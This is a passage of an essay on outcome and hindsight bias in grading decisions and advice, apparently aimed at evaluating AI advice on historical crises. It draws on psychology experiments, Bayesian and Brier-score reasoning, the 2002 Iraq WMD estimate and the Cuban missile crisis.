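The gaps correspond to a *d* of 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. Both are much larger than the average of 0.39 that Guilbault and colleagues found for hindsight bias, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. On the rating scale, 2 means "correct, all things considered" and 1 means "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too". With the two deciders combined, changing only the outcome lowered the average rating from 1.78 after a success to 0.68 after a death.

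Part of the increase since 1988 probably comes from the change in design, because people who see only one ending have no earlier rating to match. Baron and Hershey's students saw both endings of each case, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. The students gave identical ratings in 46 per cent of the pairs. Seeing both versions also makes it obvious that only the ending has changed, so anyone who thinks endings shouldn't count can choose to rate both the same.

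Someone grading advice on Berlin is in the same position. They know the airlift worked, and they have no comparison case in which the same officials made the same decision and the city starved. The larger figures from 2023 are therefore the better guide to how much knowing the outcome might change a historical grader's ratings, at least when the decision was a close call.

These results call for some caution because Aiyer and colleagues used a single scenario. People also had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded before they could rate the decision, which may have suggested that the outcome mattered. The effect isn't always small when people see both outcomes. In *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, 409 people rated decisions with good outcomes 4.79 on average and decisions with bad outcomes 3.04. The reported test, which compares two ratings from the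 same people, found an effect size of 0.73.

The 2023 participants also disagreed with Baron and Hershey's students about whether outcomes should count. Only 44 said outcomes should not count. They still showed a bias, with a *d* of 0.64, but the group is so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Most of the others said outcomes should count, with averages above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

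Most people in this sample, then, would not have called their outcome bias a mistake. Some may only have been defending the rating they had just given, because the question about outcomes came afterwards. But a tester can't assume that graders share the decision analyst's view that a decision is a bet. Some graders will mark by results because they think that is what grading means, so the tester needs to correct this in the instructions.

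Ratings also varied more after a death. For the physician's decision, the standard deviation was 1.55 after a death and 0.84 after a success. Some people condemned the decision after the patient died, while others still defended it. Graders may therefore agree more about advice that worked, and a tester could mistake that agreement for accuracy.

### Doctors judging doctors

Professional reviewers show the effect too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers did not know the purpose of the study.

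Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. All the outcomes were bad, so these differences came from the severity of the harm alone. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Caplan and colleagues did not fix the odds of a bad outcome, so their study does not cleanly measure the direct effect of the outcome on ratings. A reviewer who reads that a patient suffered permanent brain damage might infer that the emergency lasted longer than the summary suggested, which would be a fair reason to think worse of the care. The reviewers also relied on their own sense of reasonable practice, which leaves more room for the outcome to influence them than written criteria might.

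Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, added a group that read no ending at all, which neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues had. They sent four emergency cases to 191 Dutch doctors and randomly varied the ending. The table gives the percentage of doctors who judged the care adequate in three of the cases:

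| Case | Good ending | No ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In the abdominal pain case, almost all of the effect came from the bad ending. Most doctors who read no ending already approved of the care, so a good ending could not raise approval much. In the chest pain case, hardly any doctors approved without an ending, and the good ending led some to judge poor care acceptable. A test could therefore rate weak advice too high if it uses only famous successes, or sound advice too low if it uses only famous disasters.

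The fourth case, a headache, showed no outcome bias. The researchers had selected it as an example of excellent care, and the doctors put the chance of a bad result at 7 or 8 per cent whichever ending they read. Perhaps outcome bias doesn't affect how people rate very good decisions. That would be of little help in testing advice on historical crises, where the interesting decisions are the ones competent people argued about.

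Both routes seem to have operated in the other three cases. In the abdominal pain case, doctors who weren't told the outcome put the chance of a bad result at 15 per cent, and those who were told it was bad put the chance at 32 per cent. Historical case files rarely include agreed odds, so both routes can also affect a grader of crisis advice.

Plaum and colleagues say that years of experience did not affect the bias. However, the analysis they describe tests whether experienced doctors gave higher or lower marks overall, which doesn't directly show whether the outcome influenced them less.

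### Whether people judge AI advice more by its results

Graders may give outcomes more weight when the adviser is an AI than when it is a human. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book that compares Americans' reactions to similar acts by people and machines, concludes that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes". Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* explains that, in the model behind this claim, judgments of machines depended almost entirely on the amount of harm, while judgments of people depended on harm combined with perceived intention. Accidents therefore counted more heavily against machines. If this carries over to advice, graders would mark down an AI system more than a diplomat for a well-reasoned recommendation that ended in disaster.

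Other experiments give the claim less support. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 people about "Jarvis", who manages potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Many people fell ill if the season was dry, but nobody did if it was wet, because the rain diluted the fertilizer.

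The ending's effect on judgments of wrongness differed slightly between the three kinds of agent. What Jarvis knew explained more than ten times as much of the variation in those judgments as whether anyone fell ill. This is mildly encouraging for process grading because it suggests that people can judge an agent mostly by what it knew, even when the agent is a robot.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) comes closer to advice because it covers bail decisions in which an AI system or a person either advises or decides. Participants blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree in both roles, but they praised AI decision-makers less than human judges. If graders do the same, they would penalize an AI system about as much as a person for a failure but give it less credit for a success.

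Some experiments test how people judge someone who relied on a machine. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports that after a bad outcome, people judged someone who had delegated a task less harshly if a machine had failed than if a human had. After a good outcome, it made no difference whether the task had gone to a machine or a human. In *Ain't blaming you*, Ismagilova and Ploner (2025) had participants reward or penalize an agent who invested on their behalf and could let an algorithm decide. Participants gave higher rewards for better results, whether the agent or the algorithm had made the choice. Neither experiment measures how people grade the machine itself, but both are relevant to a leader who has to answer for taking an AI system's advice.

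Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots*, showed 900 people identical sequences of eight successes and failures, and attributed them to an AI model, a human forecaster or dice. Participants then decided whether to count on the next result being a success. A better record raised their confidence most when they thought it belonged to a human, less for AI and least for dice. The weaker effect for AI than for humans is hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge machines mainly by outcomes. But participants were predicting the next result, for which a track record is legitimate evidence, rather than rating a past decision.

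These experiments disagree partly because they measure different things, including blame, praise, rewards and expected success. None holds both the advice and the odds fixed while varying the ending and the supposed author. A tester could do this fairly easily by inventing a crisis, writing a single memo, and telling half the graders that it came from an AI system and the other half that it came from a diplomat. For now, the best guess is that outcome bias affects AI and human advice to roughly the same extent, with low confidence about which would suffer more. A difference would matter most in a test that compares AI systems with human advisers, because graders who knew who wrote what could favor one side even if the advice was equally good.

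## When an outcome is fair evidence about the quality of advice

One can set out the argument for ignoring outcomes altogether in four steps:

1. Advice is good or bad according to how well it uses what the adviser could have known at the time.
2. The adviser could not have known the outcome.
3. So the outcome is no part of what makes the advice good or bad.
4. So the grader should give the same mark whatever the outcome was.

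The first three steps are hard to dispute, but the fourth does not follow from the third. Doctors take a patient's temperature because they cannot see an infection directly, even though the reading is not part of the infection. Step 4 follows only if the grader already knows everything that makes the advice good or bad, which is seldom the case.

Baron and Hershey accept this, so they let a disaster count as a hint about the odds the decision-maker saw. They think such hints are most useful when the decision-maker knew a lot that the judge does not, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead the judge about it. But they point out that an outcome is no evidence of what the decision-maker valued. The events of 1949 therefore can't settle a disagreement between a grader and Lovett about how much prestige is worth a risk of war.

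Hershey and Baron returned to the question in a short paper, *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), and asked when such judgments are justified. According to a reply by Lipshitz (1995), also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticized studies that had not established that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz objected that this criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the logical mistake of arguing from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet" to "it rained".

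The probabilistic version would be that sound advice usually succeeds and this advice succeeded, so it was probably sound. The conclusion doesn't follow, because unsound advice might succeed just as often. A grader also needs to estimate how often unsound advice succeeds and how likely this advice was to be sound before the outcome was known. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then gives the probability that the advice was sound.

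### How much one outcome is worth

Suppose that sound advice succeeds 70 per cent of the time and unsound advice 50 per cent, and that before learning the outcome, the grader thinks a piece of advice is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Out of 200 such pieces, 100 are sound, and 70 of those succeed. Of the 100 unsound pieces, 50 succeed. Sound advice therefore accounts for 70 of the 120 successes (58 per cent) and 30 of the 80 failures (37.5 per cent). So one success should raise the grader's estimate of the probability that the advice was sound from 50 per cent to 58, and one failure should lower it to 37.5.

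In general, let *p* be the grader's probability that the advice is sound before learning the outcome, *a* the success rate of sound advice and *b* the success rate of unsound advice. Then:

P(sound, given success) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The probability that the advice is unsound, given success, has the same denominator, with (1 − *p*)*b* on top. Dividing one by the other gives the odds:

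- odds of soundness after a success = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *a*/*b*
- odds of soundness after a failure = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)

The last fraction in each line is the weight of the outcome, which in the example is 1.4 for a success and 0.6 for a failure. A fraction of 1 would not change the grader's opinion.

The grader's starting opinion matters a great deal. Someone who has read the adviser's reasoning closely, and is 90 per cent sure that it is sound, should only drop to 84 per cent after a failure. The difficulty of the situation matters too, as these cases show. All of them start from even odds:

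| Situation | Sound advice succeeds | Unsound advice succeeds | P(sound) after success | P(sound) after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most things fail | 20% | 10% | 67% | 47% |
| Mixed | 70% | 50% | 58% | 37.5% |
| Most things work | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |

A failure is strong evidence against an adviser when nearly everything succeeds, but tells us little when nearly everything fails. A grader who deducts the same number of marks for every bad outcome is therefore making a mistake, even in situations where outcomes should count.

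### When the weight falls to zero

The rates *a* and *b* must be success rates among cases that look the same to the grader, so they change as the grader learns more. In Baron and Hershey's bypass story, 92 per cent of patients survive the operation, whether the physician chose it after careful thought or by tossing a coin. Careless physicians do worse in general because they choose operations with worse odds, but a reader who knows the odds has already accounted for that. So *a* and *b* are both 0.92, the fraction is 1, and the patient's death should not change the rating.

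A grader who has read the same case file as the adviser, and can see the adviser's reasons, is close to this position. But the file contains no agreed odds, so the grader may have every fact and still be unsure how likely success was. Suppose the grader thinks the file of July 1948 is equally likely to have supported a 35 per cent or a 60 per cent chance for the airlift. The airlift's success favors the higher figure by 60 to 35, so the grader should now give that figure a probability of 63 per cent. The grader's best single estimate of the airlift's chances rises from 47.5 per cent to about 51.

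Fischhoff accepted this kind of learning from outcomes as legitimate. With these numbers, it justifies a shift of about three points. His students' guesses about what people without the outcome would have predicted went up by almost nine. A grader who was more uncertain at the start could fairly move further than three points, but would need to explain what they were uncertain about.

The people who were there should be graded differently, because they had actor information. The Soviets closed the roads about three months after Clay's cable about a change in their attitudes. That is fair evidence, though far from proof, that Clay had noticed something real, and a grader of Clay's warning should give it some weight. An AI system should not get similar credit for a hunch about the same officials, because it never met them and had only the file.

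### A run of cases

Baron and Hershey allow a second use of outcomes as evidence, over a series of similar decisions. Someone can learn an unfamiliar deck's share of red cards by drawing from it, but would learn nothing about that share if they already knew the deck was ordinary. Similarly, a series of outcomes can help us judge an adviser who is untested.

If an adviser is either sound throughout or unsound throughout, and the cases are independent, the grader multiplies the odds that the adviser is sound by 1.4 for every success and by 0.6 for every failure. If the grader starts at even odds, seven successes in ten cases raise the probability that the adviser is sound to 69 per cent, and five lower it to 29 per cent, so considerable doubt remains after ten crises. If the adviser keeps succeeding exactly 70 per cent of the time, the grader needs about 36 cases in total to become 95 per cent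 sure that the adviser is sound.

Independence is hard to achieve. If fifty AI systems all recommend the airlift, their successes count as one, because the blockade happened only once. One system's answers to ten questions about Berlin aren't independent either. Crises that involve the same rivals a few years apart are probably only partly independent, since a single misjudgment about Moscow could spoil the advice on several of them.

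### Scoring the probabilities in the advice

Besides recommending a choice, advice usually contains predictions, such as a 35 per cent chance that the airlift will last the winter. A grader who doesn't know the ending can check whether such a figure fits the evidence in the file and is consistent with the adviser's other figures. But only outcomes can show whether the things an adviser calls 35 per cent likely happen about 35 per cent of the time.

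The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. Let *f* be the stated probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then:

Brier score = the average of (*f* − *o*)² over all the forecasts

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible forecaster scores 1, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

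This measure is sensible because an adviser does best on average by stating the probability it believes. Suppose an event has probability *q*. A forecast of *f* scores (1 − *f*)² with probability *q* and *f*² with probability 1 − *q*, for an average of (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the penalty for being wrong about the probability, and it is zero only when *f* equals *q*. The second is luck, which no forecaster can avoid.

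That is only true on average, though, and one case is very little evidence. Suppose the airlift's real chance was 35 per cent, and one adviser said 35 while another said 80. Over many such cases the first would average 0.23 and the second 0.43. But the airlift succeeded, so in this case the first scores 0.42 and the second 0.04. The much worse forecaster gets the much better score, and would do so in 35 per cent of such cases.

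A tester would need about 18 independent forecasts like this one before the expected gap between the two advisers was twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for telling a real difference from chance. Smaller errors take far more forecasts to detect: if the real chance is always 70 per cent, it takes about 340 to distinguish an adviser who says 70 from one who says 60.

Even so, scoring forecasts can catch faults that scoring choices will miss. Outcome grading gave full marks to the adviser who recommended a bigger airlift because the Soviets would give up within days. If it had put 90 per cent on that prediction, the forecast would have scored a terrible 0.81. Scoring the forecast makes better use of the outcome, because it penalises the belief that turned out to be false. This works only for predictions about the course that was taken, so nobody can score a forecast of what the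 convoy would have met on the road.

### The 2002 estimate of Iraqi weapons

Five months before the United States invaded Iraq, US intelligence agencies gave their joint view of Iraq's weapons in a National Intelligence Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, probably including 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents. Most also thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion and found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones, and no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its capacity to make nuclear weapons after 1991.

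While the search was still going on, Wolf (2003) argued in *Looking Backward and Forward* that an unexpected outcome does not show that a probabilistic estimate was flawed. He was right that it does not prove a flaw, but it can be evidence of one, especially when the forecasters were confident. ProCon quotes a defender of the estimate as saying that the agencies had "high confidence" in the chemical and biological judgments. Suppose that careful analysts get one in ten of their high-confidence judgments wrong, and careless ones three in ten. If the analysts were initially equally likely to be careful or careless, a single miss should lower the probability that they were careful from 50 to 25 per cent.

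The agencies were wrong about Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but a grader should not treat these as three independent failures. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, explains that belief in each programme made the others more credible. For example, false reports about mobile biological laboratories from an Iraqi source code-named Curveball seem to have led analysts of the chemical programme to raise their estimates too.

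The outcome therefore gave good reason to suspect the analysis, but checking that suspicion meant reading the pre-war record. Several official inquiries did so, including the WMD Commission, which was appointed by the president and reported in 2005. Its *Case Study* of Iraq calls hindsight an "occupational hazard" of the commission's work. It faults analysts for letting the reasonable hypothesis that Iraq still had weapons harden into a presumption, so that they began to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have them. It does not blame analysts for forming that hypothesis, or for missing decisions that only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about.

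The main evidence for a nuclear programme was a set of high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. But the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The commissioners also found that virtually all the information on mobile biological laboratories came from Curveball, and that the estimate included material from another source whom officials already knew to be a fabricator.

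The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) had reached similar conclusions a year earlier. Its staff tried to disregard everything discovered after the war until they had analyzed the pre-war material. The committee acknowledged that an analysis can be completely right or completely wrong regardless of how skilfully it was done. According to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004), it still found that the agencies had overstated their conclusions or lacked the intelligence to support them, mainly because of failures in analytical technique. The staff's effort to ignore later discoveries is only mildly reassuring, because Fischhoff's students also tried to set aside a known outcome and mostly failed.

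Jervis, a political scientist who had reviewed intelligence failures for the CIA, thinks hindsight influenced the Senate committee more than the other inquiries. He says the committee nearly always assumed that the reasonable inferences were the ones that turned out to be correct. As a test, he asks whether the investigators would have written the same reports if the weapons had been found, and he finds that implausible.

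Jervis thinks better analysis would have produced a less certain estimate with much the same conclusion. Saddam had used chemical weapons and hidden weapons programmes before, and he was obstructing inspectors. As far as Jervis could tell, every other intelligence service believed Saddam had active programmes, including those of countries that opposed the war. The truth was also very strange, in that Iraqi scientists would not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared his anger. Even the evidence from the tubes was less clear than it looks now, since the Army's own experts had advised that they were poor material for rockets.

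Jervis defends the analysts in part, but he says they treated Iraqi deception as a fact when it was a hypothesis, and overlooked the significance of evidence that should have existed but didn't. They also did not reassess when UN inspectors returned in late 2002 and found nothing. That information was available before the war, so holding it against them involves no hindsight. He says the evidence would have been enough to win a civil suit against Saddam but not to convict him in a criminal trial.

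Suppose the civil standard means a probability of roughly 60 per cent and the criminal standard roughly 95. With no weapons found, an estimate of 60 gets a Brier score of 0.36 and an estimate of 95 gets a worse 0.90, which supports Jervis's view that the agencies should have been less sure. If weapons had turned up, the scores would have been 0.16 and close to 0, and the overconfident estimate would have looked better even though the evidence available in October 2002 would have been just as thin.

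Jervis's test shows how much the outcome influenced the investigators, but it can't show that the faults they found were imaginary. Curveball would still have been a fabricator if Iraq had turned out to have biological weapons. The best evidence on whether analysts could have seen the faults at the time is the objections people made before anyone knew the outcome, some of which appear in the estimate itself. The State Department's intelligence bureau judged the evidence for a revived nuclear weapons programme inadequate and thought the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets. Energy Department experts also thought the tubes were poorly suited to enriching uranium.

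These dissents partly support the commissioners on the nuclear question, since they show that competent people with access to the same intelligence could reach a different conclusion. But the Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the State Department's bureau said that Iraq might be. Jervis has the stronger case on chemical and biological weapons. The key judgments record no dissent from the claim that Iraq had them, and he knows of nobody, inside government or out, who proposed anything close to the truth.

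A grader should also be careful not to give the dissenters too much credit for being right. According to Jervis, the State Department's analysts rejected reports that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger largely because they thought Iraq would not risk a deal that was bound to be discovered. They had not read the reports more carefully than anyone else. Their assumption was better in this case, but one success is weak evidence that they generally make better assumptions.

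Another problem is that a failure prompted each of these inquiries. In *The mother of all post-mortems*, a review of Britain's official inquiry into the war, Jervis (2017) observes that successes rarely get this kind of scrutiny. If investigators examined successful estimates as closely, they might find unchecked assumptions and excessive agreement in them too. Jervis suspects that analysts agree just as often when they are right. If so, a grader who finds agreement behind a failed estimate has learned nothing about why it failed.

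American analysts had learned too much from a single outcome. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that its programme had been far more advanced than they had thought. The commissioners say this strongly influenced later assessments, and Jervis calls it overlearning. Analysts determined not to miss another hidden programme made too much of the scraps of evidence they had. The mistake of 1990 was good evidence that Iraq could hide a nuclear programme, but much weaker evidence that it was hiding one in 2002.

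## Judging advice that history did not test

Advice can match what the leader did or depart from it, and the leader's choice can turn out well or badly. That makes four cells:

| | The leader's choice ended well | The leader's choice ended badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice matches the choice** | The advised course succeeded | The advised course failed |
| **Advice departs from the choice** | Nobody tried the advised course | Nobody tried the advised course |

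Berlin provides the examples for the left-hand column, since advice to expand the airlift matches Truman's choice and advice to send the convoy departs from it. The Afghan Surge, President Obama's 2009 decision to send 30,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan, belongs in the right-hand column. It did not contain the Taliban, and most people now consider it a strategic failure, according to *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2024). Most of Obama's senior advisers had backed the surge, but Vice President Joe Biden had argued for a smaller counterterrorism mission.

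The Surge has a result, but Biden's plan and the Berlin convoy have none because they were never tried. To grade the advice in the bottom row by its outcome, the grader must guess at a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the leader had chosen differently. Baron and Hershey didn't have this problem, because they could tell their students what a rejected gamble would have paid.

### Copying winners and opposing losers

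Creeping determinism biases that guess in a predictable direction. If the case file supports a 50 per cent chance of success for the leader's choice and 60 per cent for the adviser's alternative, and the stakes are the same, the adviser is right to disagree with the leader.

If the leader's choice succeeds, the grader's estimate of its chance of success might rise by 11 points, from 50 to 61 per cent. That is about the average rise in Fischhoff's first experiment. The adviser then seems to have recommended the slightly worse option. If the leader's choice fails, the grader raises the estimated chance of failure by 11 points instead, which leaves 39 per cent for success. The adviser's option then seems better by 21 points, although its real advantage was 10.

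This assumes that the grader's estimate for the untried course stays at 60. After a failure it may well stay there, because an untried plan has no bad results to lower the estimate. Anyone can list the costs of the Surge, but a grader has to imagine those of Biden's smaller mission.

Grading advice by how events turned out tends to reward advisers for agreeing with leaders who succeeded and disagreeing with leaders who failed. An AI system that remembers how a crisis ended could match this pattern without weighing any of the evidence in the file.

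What a grader legitimately learns from an outcome can also favor the option that was not tried. The Soviets never made a serious attempt to stop the planes to Berlin, which is some evidence that Moscow did not want a war. That should raise a grader's estimate of the convoy's chances as well as the airlift's. A grader who cites Soviet caution in favor of the airlift, but still assumes the Soviets would have responded recklessly to the convoy, is applying the evidence to only one option.

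### Air strike or blockade, October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is probably the best-known case in which people judge rejected advice by the success of the option chosen instead. On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Over the next six days he and his advisers secretly considered an air attack on the sites, an invasion, a blockade and diplomacy, according to Commentary's *The Missiles of October*. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised to withdraw the missiles.

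Kennedy leaned towards a strike at first. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) quotes him as saying in a secret White House recording, "We're going to take out those missiles". Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, urged him to explore a peaceful solution first. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, recommended a swift air strike.

The main argument for a strike was that a blockade could stop new shipments but could not remove missiles already on the island. Opponents argued that nobody knew exactly how many sites there were, so the bombers might miss some, and the Soviets might respond with the surviving missiles or move against Berlin. They also argued that a strike was excessive if the warheads had not yet arrived, and that a blockade would give both sides time to think and still let Kennedy invade later. The New York Review of Books sets out these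 points and lists Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, and Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, among those who advised the blockade. Robert Kennedy, the Attorney General, also objected on moral grounds, calling a surprise attack a "Pearl Harbor in reverse".

A grader can use all of these arguments to judge advice to strike without knowing how the crisis ended. Acheson's advice does badly on this test. According to *Cold War Follies*, when someone asked him what would happen after the strike, he predicted that Moscow would destroy NATO missiles in Turkey, and that the United States would then have to attack a nuclear base inside the Soviet Union. An adviser who expects this needs a very good account of how the fighting would stop.

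Knowing the outcome adds a much less fair objection, which is that the blockade worked and so the strike was unnecessary. A rough calculation shows how much this can distort the grade. Let *g* be the amount by which a strike raises the chance of getting the missiles out, and *r* the amount by which it raises the chance of nuclear war. Let *M* be the harm if the missiles stay and *L* the harm from a nuclear war. The strike is worth ordering only if:

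*gM* > *rL*, or equivalently *L*/*M* < *g*/*r*

Suppose that, before the outcome was known, the blockade had a 50 per cent chance of getting the missiles out and a strike had an 80 per cent chance, so *g* is 30 percentage points. Suppose also that a strike would have added one point to the risk of nuclear war. The strike is then worth ordering if a nuclear war is less than 30 times as bad as leaving the missiles in Cuba. If knowing the outcome raises the blockade's apparent chance to 61 per cent, *g* falls to 19 points and the threshold falls to 19 times. A grader who thinks the blockade was bound to work will conclude that a strike could have gained nothing, and will consider every adviser who recommended one reckless.

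Most people would say a nuclear war is far more than 30 times as bad, so the advice was probably wrong on any of these figures. But misjudging the risk of war is a different mistake from recommending bombing for no benefit, and a grader influenced by the outcome will tend to confuse the two.

Acheson drew the opposite lesson from the same ending. An essay in The New York Review of Books quotes him saying afterwards that "we were too eager to liquidate this thing" and should have given the thumbscrew another turn every day. If Khrushchev gave way to a blockade, perhaps he would have conceded more under harsher pressure. His retreat fits both the theory that the blockade was just forceful enough and the theory that he would have backed down from almost anything.

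Kennedy also bargained privately and gave assurances, so the ending did not test the blockade alone either. An adviser who recommended the blockade but ruled out any bargain would get full marks under outcome grading for matching Kennedy's announced choice, even though nobody tried a blockade without a bargain. Before putting advice in the top row, a grader should check how much of it the leader followed.

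### What the Soviet documents changed

In 1992 Anatoly Gribkov, a Soviet general who had helped plan the deployment, revealed at a conference in Havana that the Soviets had also sent tactical nuclear weapons to Cuba, which are shorter-range weapons for use against troops, ships or bases. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute at George Washington University, counts 98 tactical warheads on the island: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. American intelligence found none of these during the crisis. Planners assumed that warheads for the larger missiles were in Cuba, but discounted the possibility of tactical ones. They also mistook the nuclear cruise missiles for a conventional type used in coastal defence.

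Historians still argue about whether Soviet commanders could have fired these weapons on their own authority. Gribkov said the commanders had oral permission to fire them if the Americans landed. A draft order would have given them that power if they lost contact with Moscow, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. In his *Telegram from TROSTNIK*, sent under a code name on 27 October, Malinovsky (1962) categorically forbade them to use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow.

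The National Security Archive treats the telegram as indirect evidence that commanders had believed they could fire, since Moscow would otherwise have had less need to forbid it. It concludes that they would very probably have used tactical weapons in their first salvo against a landing. The inference is reasonable, but the telegram is also evidence that Moscow was trying to keep control, and commanders might have obeyed. The argument also assumes a landing, and some advisers wanted only an air strike. Before counting the full danger against their advice, a grader has to judge how likely a strike was to lead to an invasion.

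Still, the documents are good evidence that attacking Cuba was more dangerous than it looked. If they raise *r* from one point to ten, the threshold in the calculation drops from 30 times to 3. The new figure should be used to judge whether the world was lucky that Kennedy did not attack, but not to grade advice from October 1962, because no adviser had that information. For the same reason, the advocates of the blockade should not get extra credit for avoiding a danger they had not heard of. McNamara was one of them, and the news shocked him in 1992.

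A grader can fairly ask whether an adviser allowed for unpleasant surprises, but which ones the adviser could have foreseen depends on the file's cut-off date. American photographs showed Luna launchers, which can fire either conventional or nuclear warheads, as early as 25 October. An adviser whose file stops on 21 October could not have known about them, but one who has the photographs and recommends an invasion without considering that the Lunas might be nuclear has overlooked a foreseeable risk.

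The blockade, the course that was chosen, had hidden dangers too. According to the National Security Archive (2022), the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 came close to using a nuclear torpedo on 27 October. The Americans did not know about this at the time. A grader who counts later discoveries only against the strike will overstate how much safer the blockade was.

### How experts judge what might have happened

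*Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) tested how professional observers of world politics make these judgments. In one experiment, experts worked back from the settlement of the missile crisis and estimated how likely a peaceful ending had been on each day, which shows when they thought peace became inevitable. They also estimated how likely any more violent ending had been on each day, which shows when they thought the alternatives became impossible. Each day's two figures should add up to 100 per cent, because the crisis had to end one way or the other.

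When experts judged all the violent endings together, the totals came to only slightly more than 100. But the totals rose well above 100 when they separately judged six narrower kinds of violent ending, which differed in details such as whether the fighting spread beyond the Caribbean and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. Breaking a vague possibility into specific ones, which psychologists call unpacking, makes it seem more likely, even though the vague description already covered them all.

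The same thing could easily happen to a grader of advice to strike. The grader might put the chance of a strike starting a wider war at 20 per cent. If asked separately about a Soviet attack on Turkey, a move against Berlin and an assault on the American base at Guantánamo, the grader might give each a 10 per cent chance of being the first Soviet reply, for a total of 30 per cent. The grader would then give the advice a lower mark because of how the question was worded.

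Unpacking works against creeping determinism by making people think about endings they had stopped considering. Many of the experts surprised themselves when they imagined particular scenarios. But their probabilities totalled well above 100 per cent, which is impossible, so at least some must have been too high. Tetlock and Lebow conclude that good judgment means balancing the intuitions we get from asking why something happened against those we get from asking what else could have happened. For a grader, that would mean asking both questions and then adjusting the probabilities until they total 100 per cent. The adjusted probabilities would be coherent, but nobody can check whether they are accurate, because nobody knows the true chance of war in October 1962.

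Experts who were strongly committed to a general law of world politics (for example, that nuclear powers always step back from war with one another) and preferred explanations that settle a question were more likely to reject claims that history had nearly gone another way. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reports that more open-minded experts were instead more prone to overestimate the probabilities of scenarios that had been broken down into more specific possibilities. A tester who recruits only open-minded graders may therefore get less creeping determinism but more overestimation of how likely the alternatives were.

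Experts are also selective about which near misses they believe in, as Tetlock showed in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defenses* (1998). They tended to reject a claim that something almost happened when it threatened their preferred explanation of the past. When their own forecasts had failed, they tended to accept such claims, because a forecast that nearly came true seems less mistaken. Both habits were stronger in people who valued simplicity and closure.

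Political views also affect these judgments. A year later, Tetlock reported in the *American Journal of Political Science* that liberal specialists on the Soviet Union were more willing than conservative ones to believe that the country could have avoided Stalinism, for example if the Communist Party had removed Stalin in the 1920s. Both groups had access to the facts of the case, but each had a theory of communism to defend.

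This is a serious problem for the bottom row of the table. A grader who thinks that firmness makes rivals back down will probably imagine a strike on Cuba ending quickly, and one who thinks that crises escalate by accident will imagine a catastrophe. The mark may then depend more on the grader's theory than on the advice. Adding more graders will not help if they share the theory.

### The case for counterfactuals, and the case against

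Some historians would refuse to speculate at all. In an Edge (2015) master class, Tetlock contrasted the historian E. H. Carr, who dismissed counterfactuals as a parlor game, with the economic historian Robert Fogel, who studied what the American economy would have looked like without railroads. Carr wanted historians to explain why events had to unfold as they did, which Tetlock called "almost a prescription for hindsight bias". Fogel saw that any claim about causes contains a counterfactual. For example, the claim that the blockade got the missiles out of Cuba implies that they would probably have stayed without it.

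A grader who avoids speculating by giving untried advice no marks for results is not neutral, because they have in effect assumed that the advice would have failed.

Lebow (2009) argues that counterfactuals expose assumptions that people take for granted. This is the best reason for a grader to write counterfactuals down. Others can't argue with a grader's feeling that a strike would have been a disaster. If the grader writes that the strike would have added ten percentage points to the risk of nuclear war, they can ask how the grader reached that figure.

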